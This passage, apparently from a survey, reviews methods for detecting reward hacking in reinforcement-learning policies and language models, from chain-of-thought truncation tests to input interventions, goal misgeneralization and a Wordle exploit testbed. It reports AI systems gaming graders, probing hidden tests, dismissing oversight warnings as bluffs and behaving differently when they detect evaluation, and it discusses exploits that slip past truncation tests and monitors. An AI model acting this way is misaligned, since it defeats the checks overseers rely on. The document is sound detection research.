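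A model can also answer early because it doesn't need the written reasoning. The model in Lanham and colleagues' study answered 96% of the easiest science questions correctly both with and without it, so its early answers would have earned nearly the full reward. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) measured how often models from three open families gave the same answer with and without reasoning. After correcting for weaker models' tendency to favour particular answer letters, they found that this measure was closely related to accuracy (R² = 0.74). A high rate of matching answers may therefore mean that the model knows the answers, rather than that its reasoning is a pretence.

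This is a problem for TRACE because training is meant to make models more capable. Scores stayed flat in the honest runs, except in one GRPO run, where they fell. But the training problems were hard for these small models, so the runs don't show what would happen on questions that a model learns to answer with little reasoning.

The test is less reliable on multiple-choice questions, because a model can guess from the options. Wang, Joshi and colleagues observed that models trained on such questions relied less on their reasoning, and they restrict TRACE to tasks that a model must reason to solve. The form of the reasoning also affects the score. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) found that a model using ordinary step-by-step reasoning often settled on its final answer early. When the model split a question into subquestions and answered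 them separately, it needed more of the reasoning to reach the same answer consistently. Two honest models could therefore score differently because they organise their reasoning differently.

### Exploits that take as long as the task

One exploit in the table takes as much work as an honest answer on hard questions, which breaks the first premise. Both curves therefore stay at zero until the end, and the exploit gets the same scores as the adaptive policy.

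Wang, Joshi and colleagues made their hints harder to use by replacing the answer with a calculation, for example 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. Models took longer to learn the harder versions, but with up to three steps of calculation they all ended with a reward close to 1. The researchers interpret this as support for the idea that models exploit a loophole when doing so is easier than the task. The result also shows that models can learn exploits that need some reasoning, which should be harder for TRACE to detect. The monitor did better on these exploits because the model had to write out the calculation. Using both methods would cover more cases than using either alone, although an exploit that is both slow and well disguised could escape both.

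*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that language-model agents with tools exploited their tasks more often as the number of required steps grew from two to seven. This fits the premise that exploits become attractive when honest work takes longer. But exploitation jumped sharply at five steps, which the paper attributes to the structure of the tasks, so length may not fully explain the increase.

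An exploit can also be a long search. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes models that guess an answer and verify it instead of deriving it, and conjectures that reinforcement learning encourages this because the reward for the final answer is the same either way. A model might try many candidates before one works. Its early answers would fail, so its TRACE score could be as low as that of a model that derived the answer.

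### Missing reasoning and a bad baseline

Sometimes a model produces no reasoning to cut short. With the grader that accepted any program containing "else", the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to skip its reasoning entirely, so Wang, Joshi and colleagues had to leave it out of the comparison. A tester should record such cases separately, because a sudden disappearance of reasoning needs its own explanation.

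The threshold also fails if the starting model already exploits hints. The model's average score, which sets the threshold, is then too high, and later exploits may not exceed it. For instance, if 40% of its passing responses are exploits with a score of 0.95 and the rest are honest with a score of 0.35, the threshold is 0.59 instead of 0.35 and would miss an exploit that scores 0.5. Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest setting the threshold on a small set of questions believed to have no loopholes. They also expect that a model trained to keep its score low would learn to exploit only after completing its reasoning, but they didn't test either idea.

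### Tests by other researchers

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, reran TRACE on three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and compared it with their own method, ConfLens. ConfLens cuts the reasoning in the same way, but it measures the model's confidence as the negative entropy of its prediction for the first token after the marker that begins the answer. It then takes the area under the confidence curve. It needs neither a grader nor repeated samples. The table gives F1 averaged over the three models, with GPT-4o as the monitor.

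| Setting | TRACE | ConfLens | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, openly stated hint | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics, disguised hint | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Mathematics, flawed grader | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Programming, openly stated hint | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Programming, solution in the prompt | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Programming, flawed grader | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.46 |

As in the original results, both truncation methods work well in mathematics when a model has trained on a loophole, and much less well in programming. Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute the weaker programming results to longer answers, which make it harder to estimate what the model would answer at each cut. They report that ConfLens was about 15 times faster than TRACE.

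Two details make these figures less reliable as a replication. The thresholds came from labelled validation data, which a tester looking for an unknown loophole wouldn't have. Also, for one of the models, TRACE's scores on another measure, AUROC, match those of self-consistency to three decimal places in all three mathematics settings. Self-consistency measures only how often sampled answers agree with each other. The researchers may have used agreement instead of reward in those settings, or copied the numbers by mistake.

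In *Self-Commitment Latency*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) also removed the need for a grader by comparing early answers with the model's own final answer. They recorded what share of the reasoning it took before at least four out of five early answers matched. They tested this on 50 school mathematics problems, each with and without a line stating the correct answer. The median was 73% of the reasoning without the hint and 3% with it. The AUROC, the probability that the measure ranks a random hinted response as more suspicious than a random honest one, was 0.878.

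That experiment shows less about gaming than TRACE's experiments do, because the model hadn't been trained on any loophole. The hint stayed in the prompt during the early answers, so the measure detects that an answer was available, whether or not the model relied on it. On the four problems where the model had the hint and still answered wrongly, it settled on its answer late, like a model solving the problem without using a hint. On some easy problems, the model settled on its answer early in both conditions.

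*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026), co-written by one of TRACE's developers, reports a less favourable result for TRACE. The paper introduces its own method, GRIFT, which computes how the model's parameters would have to change to make each response more likely, groups responses with similar changes, and has an expert judge (a language model in the experiments) label a few examples from each group. The tests covered several points in training, before exploitation had taken over completely. TRACE had an F1 of about 60% on programming and on multiple-choice logic questions, compared with about 80% for GRIFT. In mathematics, TRACE reached at most 53% in the early steps. TRACE's near-perfect result in the original study began only once the exploiting model earned more reward than the honest one. TRACE therefore seems better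 at confirming an established exploit than at catching a new one, although early detection would be more useful to a developer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also found exploits harder to detect when a model had only begun to use them.

Wang, Pham and colleagues then used the scores to filter training data. They stopped training before exploitation became dominant, sampled responses that earned the reward, removed suspected exploits, and trained the model to imitate the rest. The table gives accuracy on the real task.

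| Training data | Mathematics | Programming | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Selected with TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Selected with GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |

TRACE did slightly better than random selection in mathematics and logic and no better in programming. The test sets had 440, 271 and 230 questions, so its lead in logic was about five questions. In mathematics, 71% of the responses TRACE selected as clean passed the counterfactual test, compared with 88% for GRIFT.

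*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) also gives evidence that a monitor can outperform measures of this general kind. It compared several behavioural measures with human judgements of whether a model's stated reasoning had produced its answer. On correct answers, the measures had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.67, while a language model prompted to judge the reasoning reached 0.83. On incorrect answers, none of the measures did detectably better than chance, and the judge's AUROC fell to 0.68. Unfaithful reasoning isn't the same as reward gaming, and unlike TRACE, these measures didn't use a proxy reward. Still, the weak results on incorrect answers are a concern for any test that doesn't use the grader, because a flawed grader often rewards wrong answers.

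## Changing what the policy sees

Early answering changes how much of its own reasoning a model can use but keeps the question the same. A tester can also change the policy's inputs, for example by giving it the wrong difficulty rating for a question or an old sensor reading, and record whether its actions and results change.

### Why a log is not enough

A log can show a strong link between an input and an action even if the input has no effect on the action. Both may follow the clock, like the postures and commands of the walking robots. The input may also be a consequence of earlier actions. For example, *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A neural network that learns to imitate the driver can predict braking from the light, because a driver who is braking usually keeps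 braking. It imitates recorded drives well, but on the road it doesn't start to brake when a pedestrian appears, because the light is still off.

Braking would be correlated with the light in logs of both the driver and the network. A tester can tell the two apart by switching the light on and off by hand, since only the network's braking would change with the light. A log gives p(A | X), the probability of action A when the input happens to be X, while an intervention gives p(A | do(X)), the probability of A when the tester sets the input to X, regardless of what would normally have determined it.

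De Haan and colleagues demonstrated the problem by adding the previous action to the inputs of networks trained to imitate an expert, on two control tasks and three Atari games. The networks without this input approached the expert's reward as they received more demonstrations, while those with it needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In Pong, the network that received the previous action predicted the expert's moves on new recordings more accurately but earned less reward when it played. These networks learned by imitation rather than from reward, but logs of a reinforcement-learning policy can mislead a tester in the same way.

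### What each change isolates

| Change | What the policy still has | What a loss of success indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze an input at its first value | The situation at the start | The policy uses updates during the episode |
| Delay an input by one step | The same information, late | The policy needs current information |
| Shuffle an input across episodes, within the same step | Realistic values with their usual timing | The policy uses facts about the particular episode |
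| Replace one feature with a fixed value | All the other features | The policy uses that feature |
| Use the best fixed action | Nothing | Adapting was worth something, even if only to the clock |

The last row is the simplest of the open-loop baselines. Unlike freezing, shuffling can test whether the policy uses an input that stays constant throughout an episode, such as the difficulty of a question. In the running example, shuffling the difficulty among the questions would turn the adaptive policy into the shuffled policy.

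Altering a trained policy's inputs measures how much that policy relies on them. If the tester retrains the policy without an input, the new policy may learn to use a substitute, so the test instead measures how much performance depends on having that input available.

The tester should record actions as well as success. Suppose a policy runs three checks on easy questions and four on hard ones. If the tester swaps the two difficulties in the policy's input, the policy changes its actions on every question but still answers them all correctly.

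### Swapping the easy and hard labels

Suppose the policies in the running example read the difficulty from a label. The tester now labels every easy question "hard" and every hard question "easy", without changing the questions or the grader.

| Policy | Checks on easy / hard after the swap | Proxy success before | Proxy success after | True success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 3 / 1 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
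| Constant | 4 / 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shuffled | 1 or 3 / 1 or 3 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Cheap exploit | 0 / 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Costly exploit | 3 / 1 | 100% | 50% | 0% |

The adaptive policy runs two unnecessary checks on each easy question and too few on each hard one. The false-stamp exploit fails both kinds of question, because it uses its stamp on easy questions, where the grader rejects it, and runs only one check on hard ones. The record-rewriting exploit changes the grader's record on easy questions, so its wrong answers pass, but it fails the hard questions.

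A fall in success when the label is changed proves that a policy relies on the label, but not that it uses the label well. The policy with the largest fall is an exploit, and the constant policy answers every question correctly with no fall. Changing the label can even help a policy that uses it badly, such as one that runs three checks on easy questions and one on hard questions, whose success would rise from 50% to 100%.

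The adaptive policy and the costly exploit have the same proxy success before and after the swap. Failure after an input is altered points to gaming if the policy had no legitimate use for that input, which is why Wang, Joshi and colleagues could use wrong hints to label exploits. But a good policy should use difficulty, so failure after difficulty is altered does not by itself point to gaming.

### A bridge-maintenance policy with the wrong date

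*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) altered the inputs of a policy that schedules maintenance for three bridges over 20 years. Each bridge has a condition from 9 (excellent) to 0 (failed), which drops by at most one level a year without maintenance. Every year the policy chooses to do nothing, minor maintenance, major maintenance or a replacement on each bridge. These cost 0, 1, 2 and 4 units respectively, paid from a shared budget of 10 units that resets every four years. The yearly reward is 1 − cost/12, and the episode ends early if a bridge fails. The policy's inputs include the three conditions, the remaining budget, the year and the position in the four-year cycle.

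Gross specified the probability of every change in the bridges' condition, so a program called a model checker could follow the policy through every state it might reach and compute exact probabilities. Differences between results therefore can't come from sampling noise. With correct inputs, the probability that a bridge fails within 20 years was 3.55%, compared with 0% for the best possible policy. The table shows the probability that the policy ever empties its budget.

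| Test | Setting | Probability, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the budget | 9 | 2.02 |
| | 10 (as in training) | 1.17 |
| | 11 | 0.47 |
| Cycle position the policy receives | 0 (start) | 0.14 |
| | 1 | 1.49 |
| | 2 | 4.89 |
| | 3 (end) | 0.42 |

Gross takes the decline as the budget rises from 9 to 11 as a sign that the policy behaves sensibly when its resources change. This is weak evidence, because a policy that spent the same amounts regardless of its budget would also tend to empty a larger budget less often.

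The low probabilities don't prove that the policy saves its budget either, because repeated attempts to overspend could produce the same figures. If the policy chooses an action it can't afford, the simulator substitutes the first affordable action on its list, which appears to be doing nothing on all three bridges. The policy's most common choice costs 4 units. After two such choices it has 2 units left, so a third would spend nothing and the budget wouldn't reach zero.

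For the cycle test, Gross gave the policy the same cycle position every year while the real cycle continued. If the policy ignored this input, all four probabilities would equal the original 1.17 per million. The highest is 34 times the lowest, so the policy uses the cycle position.

Gross expected a policy that exploits the reset to spend freely at position 3, just before the reset, and concludes from the low figure there that the policy hasn't learned to do so. But according to the paper's description of the model, the budget resets before the simulator deducts the cost of that year's work. Position 2 is therefore the last chance to spend leftover money, and the probability peaks there. So the policy may have learned to spend its leftover money, although the effect on this measure is tiny.

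In the horizon test, the policy was always shown a year near the end of the 20-year episode: "year 16" in years 0, 4, 8 and 12, "year 17" in years 1, 5, 9 and 13, and so on. The probability of a bridge failure rose to 7.54%. Gross calls this reward hacking, arguing that the policy has learned to save on maintenance near the end because any later failure falls outside the episode.

The test shows that the policy's maintenance depends on the year. Gross also remarks that "other budget cycles are the same as baseline", but the paper doesn't explain the remark. If it means that fixing the year to an earlier cycle left the failure probability unchanged, then a wrong year doesn't always do harm.

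It is less clear whether the policy is gaming. A bridge in condition 5 at year 16 can't fail before year 20, so repairing it then can only lower the reward. Any policy that takes the time limit into account should do less maintenance in those last years, and bridges would fail if it did that little for all 20. Like the Hopper's final leap, this is gaming only if the designer cares about what happens after the limit, as a city that has to keep using its bridges obviously would.

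To settle the question, a tester would have to give the policy the correct year and measure the condition in which it leaves the bridges at year 20. Gross doesn't report this. The policy also seems to exploit the limit only partially. Doing nothing on all three bridges would have earned the most when the bridges were healthy and two years were left, but the policy never chose this in any state it could reach.

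A policy can rely on a feature without needing its precise value. In another test, Gross coarsened an input instead of falsifying it, replacing bridge 1's exact condition with one of three values. The failure probability hardly changed (3.542% against 3.547%), even though that condition ranked above those of the other two bridges on a gradient-based measure, which estimates how strongly the policy's output responds to small changes in each input.

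These results are exact only for Gross's model, which uses invented deterioration rates, and they describe a single training run. The method also requires a policy without memory and a model small enough to check.

### Old and shuffled readings for a training controller

In *FSPO*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested most of the changes in the earlier table on one policy, a controller that adjusts a language model's reinforcement learning while it runs. The controller receives training readings such as the average reward, the entropy and how far the model has drifted from its starting point. At each of eight intervals, it picks a conservative, balanced or exploratory preset. The preset determines, among other things, how random the sampling is, how many attempts the model makes at each prompt (2, 4 or 7) and how often the grader scores each attempt.

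In the experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model was trained to repair structured data. The table gives the model's accuracy on held-out problems and on a different type of problem, the share of intervals in which training broke a stability limit, and how often the controller changed its preset.

| Controller's readings | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy on the different type | Unstable intervals | Preset changes |
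|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full and current | 66.11% | 59.43% | 1.4% | 41.2% |
| Frozen at the start | 62.77% | 54.98% | 4.3% | 16.7% |
| One interval late | 64.39% | 57.02% | 2.6% | 28.6% |
| Shuffled within each interval | 62.31% | 54.47% | 4.9% | 33.4% |
| None (best fixed preset) | 60.08% | 52.43% | 6.1% | 0% |

The controller with full readings beat the best fixed preset by about 6 points on held-out problems. Freezing the readings at their starting values removed 3.3 of those points, so the remaining 2.7 don't require any later readings. The frozen controller still changed its preset 16.7% of the time, probably because its inputs also include the interval number and the remaining budget. Part of its advantage over the fixed preset may therefore come from a schedule based on elapsed time.

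With shuffled readings, the controller changed its preset twice as often as with frozen ones but did slightly worse, so frequent changes weren't enough to produce the gain. Hu and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from matching the preset to the state of the run. Accuracy on held-out problems is also a better measure here than the controller's own reward, which an exploit could raise. The shuffled controller still beat the fixed preset by 2.2 points, but shuffling within an interval preserves the typical reading for that stage and so leaves any useful schedule intact.

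They also ran these tests in a simulation, and the changes ranked in the same order of severity. Shuffling did the most damage (a loss of 0.286 on their progress measure), followed by freezing (0.248) and delay (0.140). Holding the readings about the grader at their average caused a loss of 0.174, and holding the drift reading fixed caused a loss of 0.082. The paper doesn't clearly state the unit of these losses, so their order is more informative than their size.

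Each result in the table comes from three training runs, and the difference between freezing and shuffling is within the uncertainty. The paper also gives the frozen controller's accuracies, 62.77% and 54.98%, for a controller that learned from initial readings only, for one without these readings, and for "frozen or shuffled telemetry", although the shuffled controller has its own, lower figures. So it is unclear whether Hu and colleagues retrained the controller or froze the inputs of a finished one. If they froze the inputs of a finished one, some of the drop in accuracy could come from an unfamiliar combination of old readings and a clock that keeps running.

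### Inputs that could never occur

Altered inputs can describe impossible situations. For example, shuffling one column in a table about people can produce retired children (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026, *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*). A network's response to such an input depends on how it extrapolates, which may have little to do with its normal behaviour.

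Extrapolation can even make a model appear to rely on an irrelevant feature. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) gives an example in which the outcome depends only on x₁, but x₂ is correlated with x₁. Shuffling x₂ exaggerates its importance to a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, because the shuffled points lie far from the forest's training data.

In the cycle test on the bridge policy, the policy received two contradictory inputs in three years out of four, because the year determines the position in the cycle. The horizon test avoided this contradiction by replacing each year with one at the same position in the cycle.

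The usual remedy is to shuffle values only among similar cases. Borgonovo and colleagues build on a method that predicts the feature from all the others, shuffles only the prediction errors, and adds them back to the predictions. With two features correlated at 0.95, some of the new points still fell outside the possible range. Converting each feature to a normal distribution before shuffling and back afterwards kept the points among the original data. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that this reproduces the original distribution if the converted features are jointly normal. Hu and colleagues used a simpler restriction in their simulation, exchanging readings only between runs of the same kind at the same interval.

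A tester who controls the environment can instead change its starting state and let the rest of the episode follow from it. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) do this in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* to find inputs that accompany an expert's actions without influencing them, and then hide those inputs from an imitator. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the method never hides an input that influences the expert. In the running example, the tester would replace an easy question with a hard one instead of changing the label. The input would then be realistic, but every feature that goes with difficulty would change too.

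### Features that stand in for each other

When two features carry the same information, removing only one may not reveal that the policy uses it. Suppose every hard question is both long and labelled "hard", and a policy runs three checks if it finds either sign. Removing only the label has no effect, and neither does only shortening the question. Doing both makes the policy fail every hard question, and its success rate falls to 50%.

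Restricting a shuffle to similar cases makes this problem worse. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns that restricted shuffles can substantially underestimate the importance of highly correlated features. If two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.95, less than 10% of the variance in one remains once the other is fixed, so a restricted shuffle barely changes it. The restriction may therefore replace an exaggerated estimate of a feature's importance with one that is too low.

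Testers can look for such pairs by altering features separately and then together. If the joint loss is much larger than the sum of the separate losses, the policy was able to use either feature in place of the other. In Hu and colleagues' simulation, the losses from fixing the grader readings and the drift reading at their averages add up to 0.256, close to the 0.248 from freezing all the readings. That gives no sign of strong masking, although the two kinds of change aren't quite equivalent.

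### Policies that remember

A policy with memory may be able to reconstruct an input the tester has hidden. For example, it can compensate for a one-step delay by remembering its last action and predicting the result. Similarly, AnySearch may have replaced its missing counter by counting its own searches.

Memory also brings back the brake-light problem, because a record of the past reveals earlier actions. De Haan and colleagues cite a driving simulation that compared networks with and without access to the car's past positions. The network with access predicted recorded driving better, but it scored 145 for distance driven, compared with 269 for the other.

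Other driving researchers had responded by randomly removing, during training, inputs that might reveal past actions. De Haan and colleagues extended this idea by training one network on random subsets of the inputs and telling it which ones were present. They then ran it with different subsets, used a regression to estimate how each input affected the return, and kept the best subset. This worked significantly better than random removal alone. Training on random subsets also makes missing inputs familiar to the network, so hiding one no longer creates a situation it could not have met in training.

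These methods change how the policy learns, so they can't test an already trained policy. For a trained policy, the tester can change every input that carries the information, starting at the first step, and clear the memory between steps if the policy can work without it. Gross avoids the problem by analysing only policies without memory.

### Edited prompts

When the policy is a language model, an edit meant to change one feature of the prompt usually changes others. Rewording an easy question so that it looks hard also changes its length and vocabulary. Deleting a search agent's budget counter changes the format of the prompt as well as the information in it.

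To help separate these effects, the tester can make a comparison edit, a second change of similar size that leaves the feature of interest alone, and subtract its effect from that of the first. For example, the tester might reword an easy question so that it stays easy. Replacing a correct hint with a wrong one in the same place comes close to changing a single thing, because the hint's information is all in one number. The difficulty of an ordinary question depends on more than one word, so the tester needs several rewordings of each question and should attribute an effect to difficulty only if it appears in most of them.

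## Why passing every test does not settle the matter

Apart from the true score, every measurement so far has come out the same for the adaptive policy and the costly exploit. Better statistics would not change this, for a simple reason:

1. The tests use only the policy's inputs, its actions and the proxy reward.
2. If the tester records an action as a number of checks, the adaptive policy and the costly exploit take the same actions and earn the same proxy reward in every situation the tester tries.
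3. So no test of this kind can separate them.

A test is a calculation on recorded data. If two policies produce every possible record with the same probability, the test has the same distribution of results for both. Collecting more data or combining more tests does not change this.

The tests still provide information. Suppose a tester initially considers the five example policies equally likely, at 20% each. Tests that rule out the constant policy, the shuffled policy and the cheap exploit raise the adaptive policy and the costly exploit to 50% each. More tests of the same kind do not change those odds.

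Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, makes a general version of this argument about tests of whether a language model has the aims its developers intended. Let θ be a hypothesis about the model's aims, and P_θ(D) the probability that a model with those aims produces the test data D. If

P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every possible D,

no rule based on the data can tell θ from θ′. The main result concerns models whose behaviour depends on some sign that a test is under way, such as the style of the prompt. Such a model can comply throughout a finite test and behave differently elsewhere. As a demonstration, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that complied perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and behaved differently when the prompt conveyed the same thing indirectly. This proves that such models can exist, but not that ordinary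 training produces them.

In the running example, the two policies behave differently on every hard question, but the record omits the difference, so a tester needs a fuller record. With a model that recognises tests, the difference lies in situations nobody tested, so the tester needs more varied situations, even though the record may be complete.

### Recording what each check does

If the tester logs the command that each check runs, premise 2 fails on the first hard question, because the adaptive policy's commands gather evidence while the costly exploit's commands write to the grader's record. Many systems already keep such logs, so this is often the easiest remedy.

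It assumes that the log covers the exploit's route and that somebody reading the log recognises the exploit. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol packaged exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. A log that only counted submissions would not have shown this. Detailed logs also bring back the small-sample bias in mutual information, so the tester has to sort the commands into types and decide which types are legitimate.

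### Changing the situation

The tester could instead make the grader's record read-only. The adaptive policy would still pass every question, while the exploit that writes to the record would fail the hard ones. But the tester would first have to suspect tampering with the record, and a more flexible exploit could try to write to it, fail, and then use its three remaining checks to answer honestly. It would pass, although its fourth check would show up in the count.

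Even when a change of situation exposes gaming, the reason for it can stay unclear. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes tests on checkpoints from the training of OpenAI's o3 model. The prompt hinted that an odd number would earn reward, though giving one went against the instructions. The model followed the hint more often late in reinforcement learning than early on. It followed the hint less often when the hint referred to a "cost" or "loss" instead of a reward, which suggests that it wasn't just following any hint. Late in training, it still followed the hint some of the time when the prompt called this misaligned or warned that a human would read its reasoning. It sometimes reasoned that the warning was a bluff.

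Participants discussing these results disagreed about the model's motive. The model might pursue reward for its own sake or as a means to some other goal, and one participant concluded that "we can't tell what it is". Another replied that a model with a hidden long-term goal would avoid such an obvious exploit, because being caught could lead to retraining. The answer was that misbehaviour on this scale rarely leads to retraining, so the model would have little to lose. On that view, the behaviour fits either motive.

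### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A policy can also respond to the state and earn its training reward without gaming it, yet still have learned the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) gave the first demonstrations of this, using simple video games with randomly generated levels.

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
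|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is always at the right-hand end | The coin is in a random place | Ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin |
| Maze, first version | The cheese is always in the top right corner | The cheese is in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze, second version | The goal is a yellow line | There is a red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem in 89% of cases |
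| Keys and Chests | There are twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

In the last game only opening chests earned reward, so the extra keys were worthless.

These agents passed through unfamiliar levels competently, avoiding enemies and obstacles, so their actions clearly depended on the state. The reward had no loophole either, since the designers wanted the agents to get the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) defines the problem formally. The agent acts as if it were maximising some other reward R′ both in training and afterwards, but an agent maximising the intended reward R would act the same way only in training. An independent true score measured on the training levels therefore wouldn't help, and the tester needs levels on which the two goals conflict.

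*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the condition that the model must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation. This excludes an agent that heads for the coin but can't make the jump.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun. In the maze, varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner helped less, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

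*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why ordinary training may fail to correct a wrong goal that only a few levels expose. Suppose a coin is worth 10 and lies at the right-hand end in 98% of levels. An agent that always runs right, and never hits a misplaced coin by accident, averages 9.8 out of 10. Correcting it would raise the average by only 0.2, so training that maximises the average may leave it uncorrected. But its regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, is 10 on the other levels, so a method that minimises the worst expected regret concentrates on those. The paper proves that approximately maximising average reward can produce the wrong goal, while approximately minimising the worst expected regret can't. In its grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods resisted the problem better than ordinary randomised training, although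 they didn't always find a policy with minimal regret. These methods don't help if no training level separates reaching the coin from running right.

### One seed is one policy

The goal an agent learns can depend on chance. Every training run starts from a random seed, a number that determines the network's initial weights and the order of random events. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version of the second maze to find out how much the seed matters.

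In one experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line and then chose between a green line and a yellow gem. Many preferred the line and others the gem, although the agents differed only in their random seed and most still moved through the maze competently. This seems to be because images store yellow as a combination of the red and green channels, so an agent can learn to detect the yellow line through either one. Agents that used the green channel would prefer the green line, and those that used the red channel would prefer the gem. In a later experiment, an agent's preference between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line, which supports this explanation but leaves much of the variation unexplained.

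Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 512 agents on a white line and found only one that was highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one seed in 512 produces a behaviour, a tester has about a 2% chance of finding it with ten seeds and needs about 1,500 seeds for a 95% chance. This agent's rarity is partly a product of the search, because they examined 22 measurements per agent for anything unusual, and some agent will always be unique in some respect. The split between the line and the gem doesn't have this problem.

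Test results for one trained policy may not hold if the developer retrains with another seed. The new policy may earn the same training reward but behave differently in new situations, so the tester has to repeat the tests. Testing one policy with many evaluation seeds doesn't measure this variation.

### Looking inside the policy

If two policies behave identically in every test but would behave differently elsewhere, they must differ internally. Santos-Grueiro argues that only information beyond inputs and outputs could tell such policies apart. This is a reason to examine the internals, but it is not evidence that current methods for doing so are good enough.

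Finding a component of the network that represents the grader's record would not by itself distinguish the costly exploit from the adaptive policy. The exploit needs such a component, but the adaptive policy could have one too, perhaps because the record contains useful feedback. The tester would have to alter the component and see whether the answers or the commands change. Earlier examples of this approach relied on prior knowledge. The study that traced improved direct answers back to thinking could compare two known modes of the original model, and the GRIFT method needed a judge to label examples from each group of responses. Training with a new seed may also produce a network that does the same job with different components.

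### Measuring true success

In the running example, an expert can obtain an independent true score by marking the answers to ten randomly chosen questions. This is enough to distinguish the costly exploit from the adaptive policy with near certainty, because the exploit gets half of all questions wrong and so has a 1 in 1,024 chance of answering all ten correctly.

Real exploits may do less visible damage. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports experiments in which one policy solved more games while getting worse by a finer measure. In Wordle, a player has six guesses at a secret word. After each guess, a green tile marks a letter in the right place and a yellow tile marks a letter that belongs elsewhere in the word. The author used a language model with 0.5 billion parameters and a list of 156 words so that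 the computer could calculate the exact probability of every guess.

The model first learned from 24,000 examples of sensible play, which produced a version called the ancestor. Further training with an honest reward produced a "faithful" policy. The true score, called graded truth, gives more credit for solving a game in fewer turns.

Two checks defined what would count as an exploit. The first, made before training, was whether a proxy reward was plausible. The faithful policy had to score at least 1.5 times as high as random play, and the proxy had to correlate with graded truth at 0.30 or higher.

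| Proxy reward | Faithful policy's score relative to random play | Correlation with graded truth | First gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green worth twice as much as yellow | 2.41 | +0.75 | Pass |
| Green and yellow worth the same | 1.91 | +0.72 | Pass |
| Yellow worth more than green | 1.72 | +0.67 | Pass |
| Only yellow counts | 0.79 | −0.16 | Fail |

The second gate compared a trained policy with the ancestor on 200 games. The policy counted as an exploit only if its proxy score was higher than the ancestor's and its graded truth was lower.

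### Seven runs without a lasting exploit

The author tried seven times to produce an exploit with GRPO, making the proxy easier to exploit as the runs went on, but none passed the second gate. Two of the early runs produced better players, which solved 66.5% and 68.0% of games, compared with 57.5% for the ancestor in the same round of evaluation.

One reason was that the exploit added little reward. When the training code averaged the proxy over the turns of a game, collecting yellow tiles gained only about 0.03 to 0.04 over normal play. Adding up the proxy over all turns instead gave longer games a higher reward. For the proxy that favoured yellow, stalling then scored about 3.3 in total, compared with about 2.05 for a quick solution. The sixth run used this summed reward, and the seventh also removed the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Both ended with proxy scores slightly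 below the ancestor's.

In the sixth run, the author reported stalling that later disappeared. The average game length rose to 5.38 and then 6.00 turns about two thirds of the way through, and was back at 3.75 by the end. These figures are consistent with averages over eight games, and each training group had eight games with the same secret word. A few difficult words could therefore have caused the rise, so it is uncertain whether the policy ever learned to stall.

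The seven failures show that training doesn't always produce an exploit, even when the proxy is plausible and exploitable, at least in short runs with a small model that already plays well. So a tester who finds no gaming in a finished policy can't conclude that the reward is sound.

### Exploits built by imitation

The author then wrote a program that picks words for their expected proxy reward and trained the model to imitate it. In some versions the program exploited the proxy for the first few turns and then played to win. These are the policies that passed the second gate, with some rows from different rounds of evaluation:

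| Policy | Games solved | Graded truth | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 53.0% | 0.245 | 0.390 |
| Faithful | 58.0% | 0.256 | 0.396 |
| HF: exploits throughout | 12.5% | 0.047 | 0.521 |
| HF-lite: the same with less training | 24.0% | 0.101 | 0.442 |
| HL3: exploits for five turns | 52.0% | 0.141 | 0.522 |
| HL5: between four and five turns | 64.5% | 0.207 | 0.527 |

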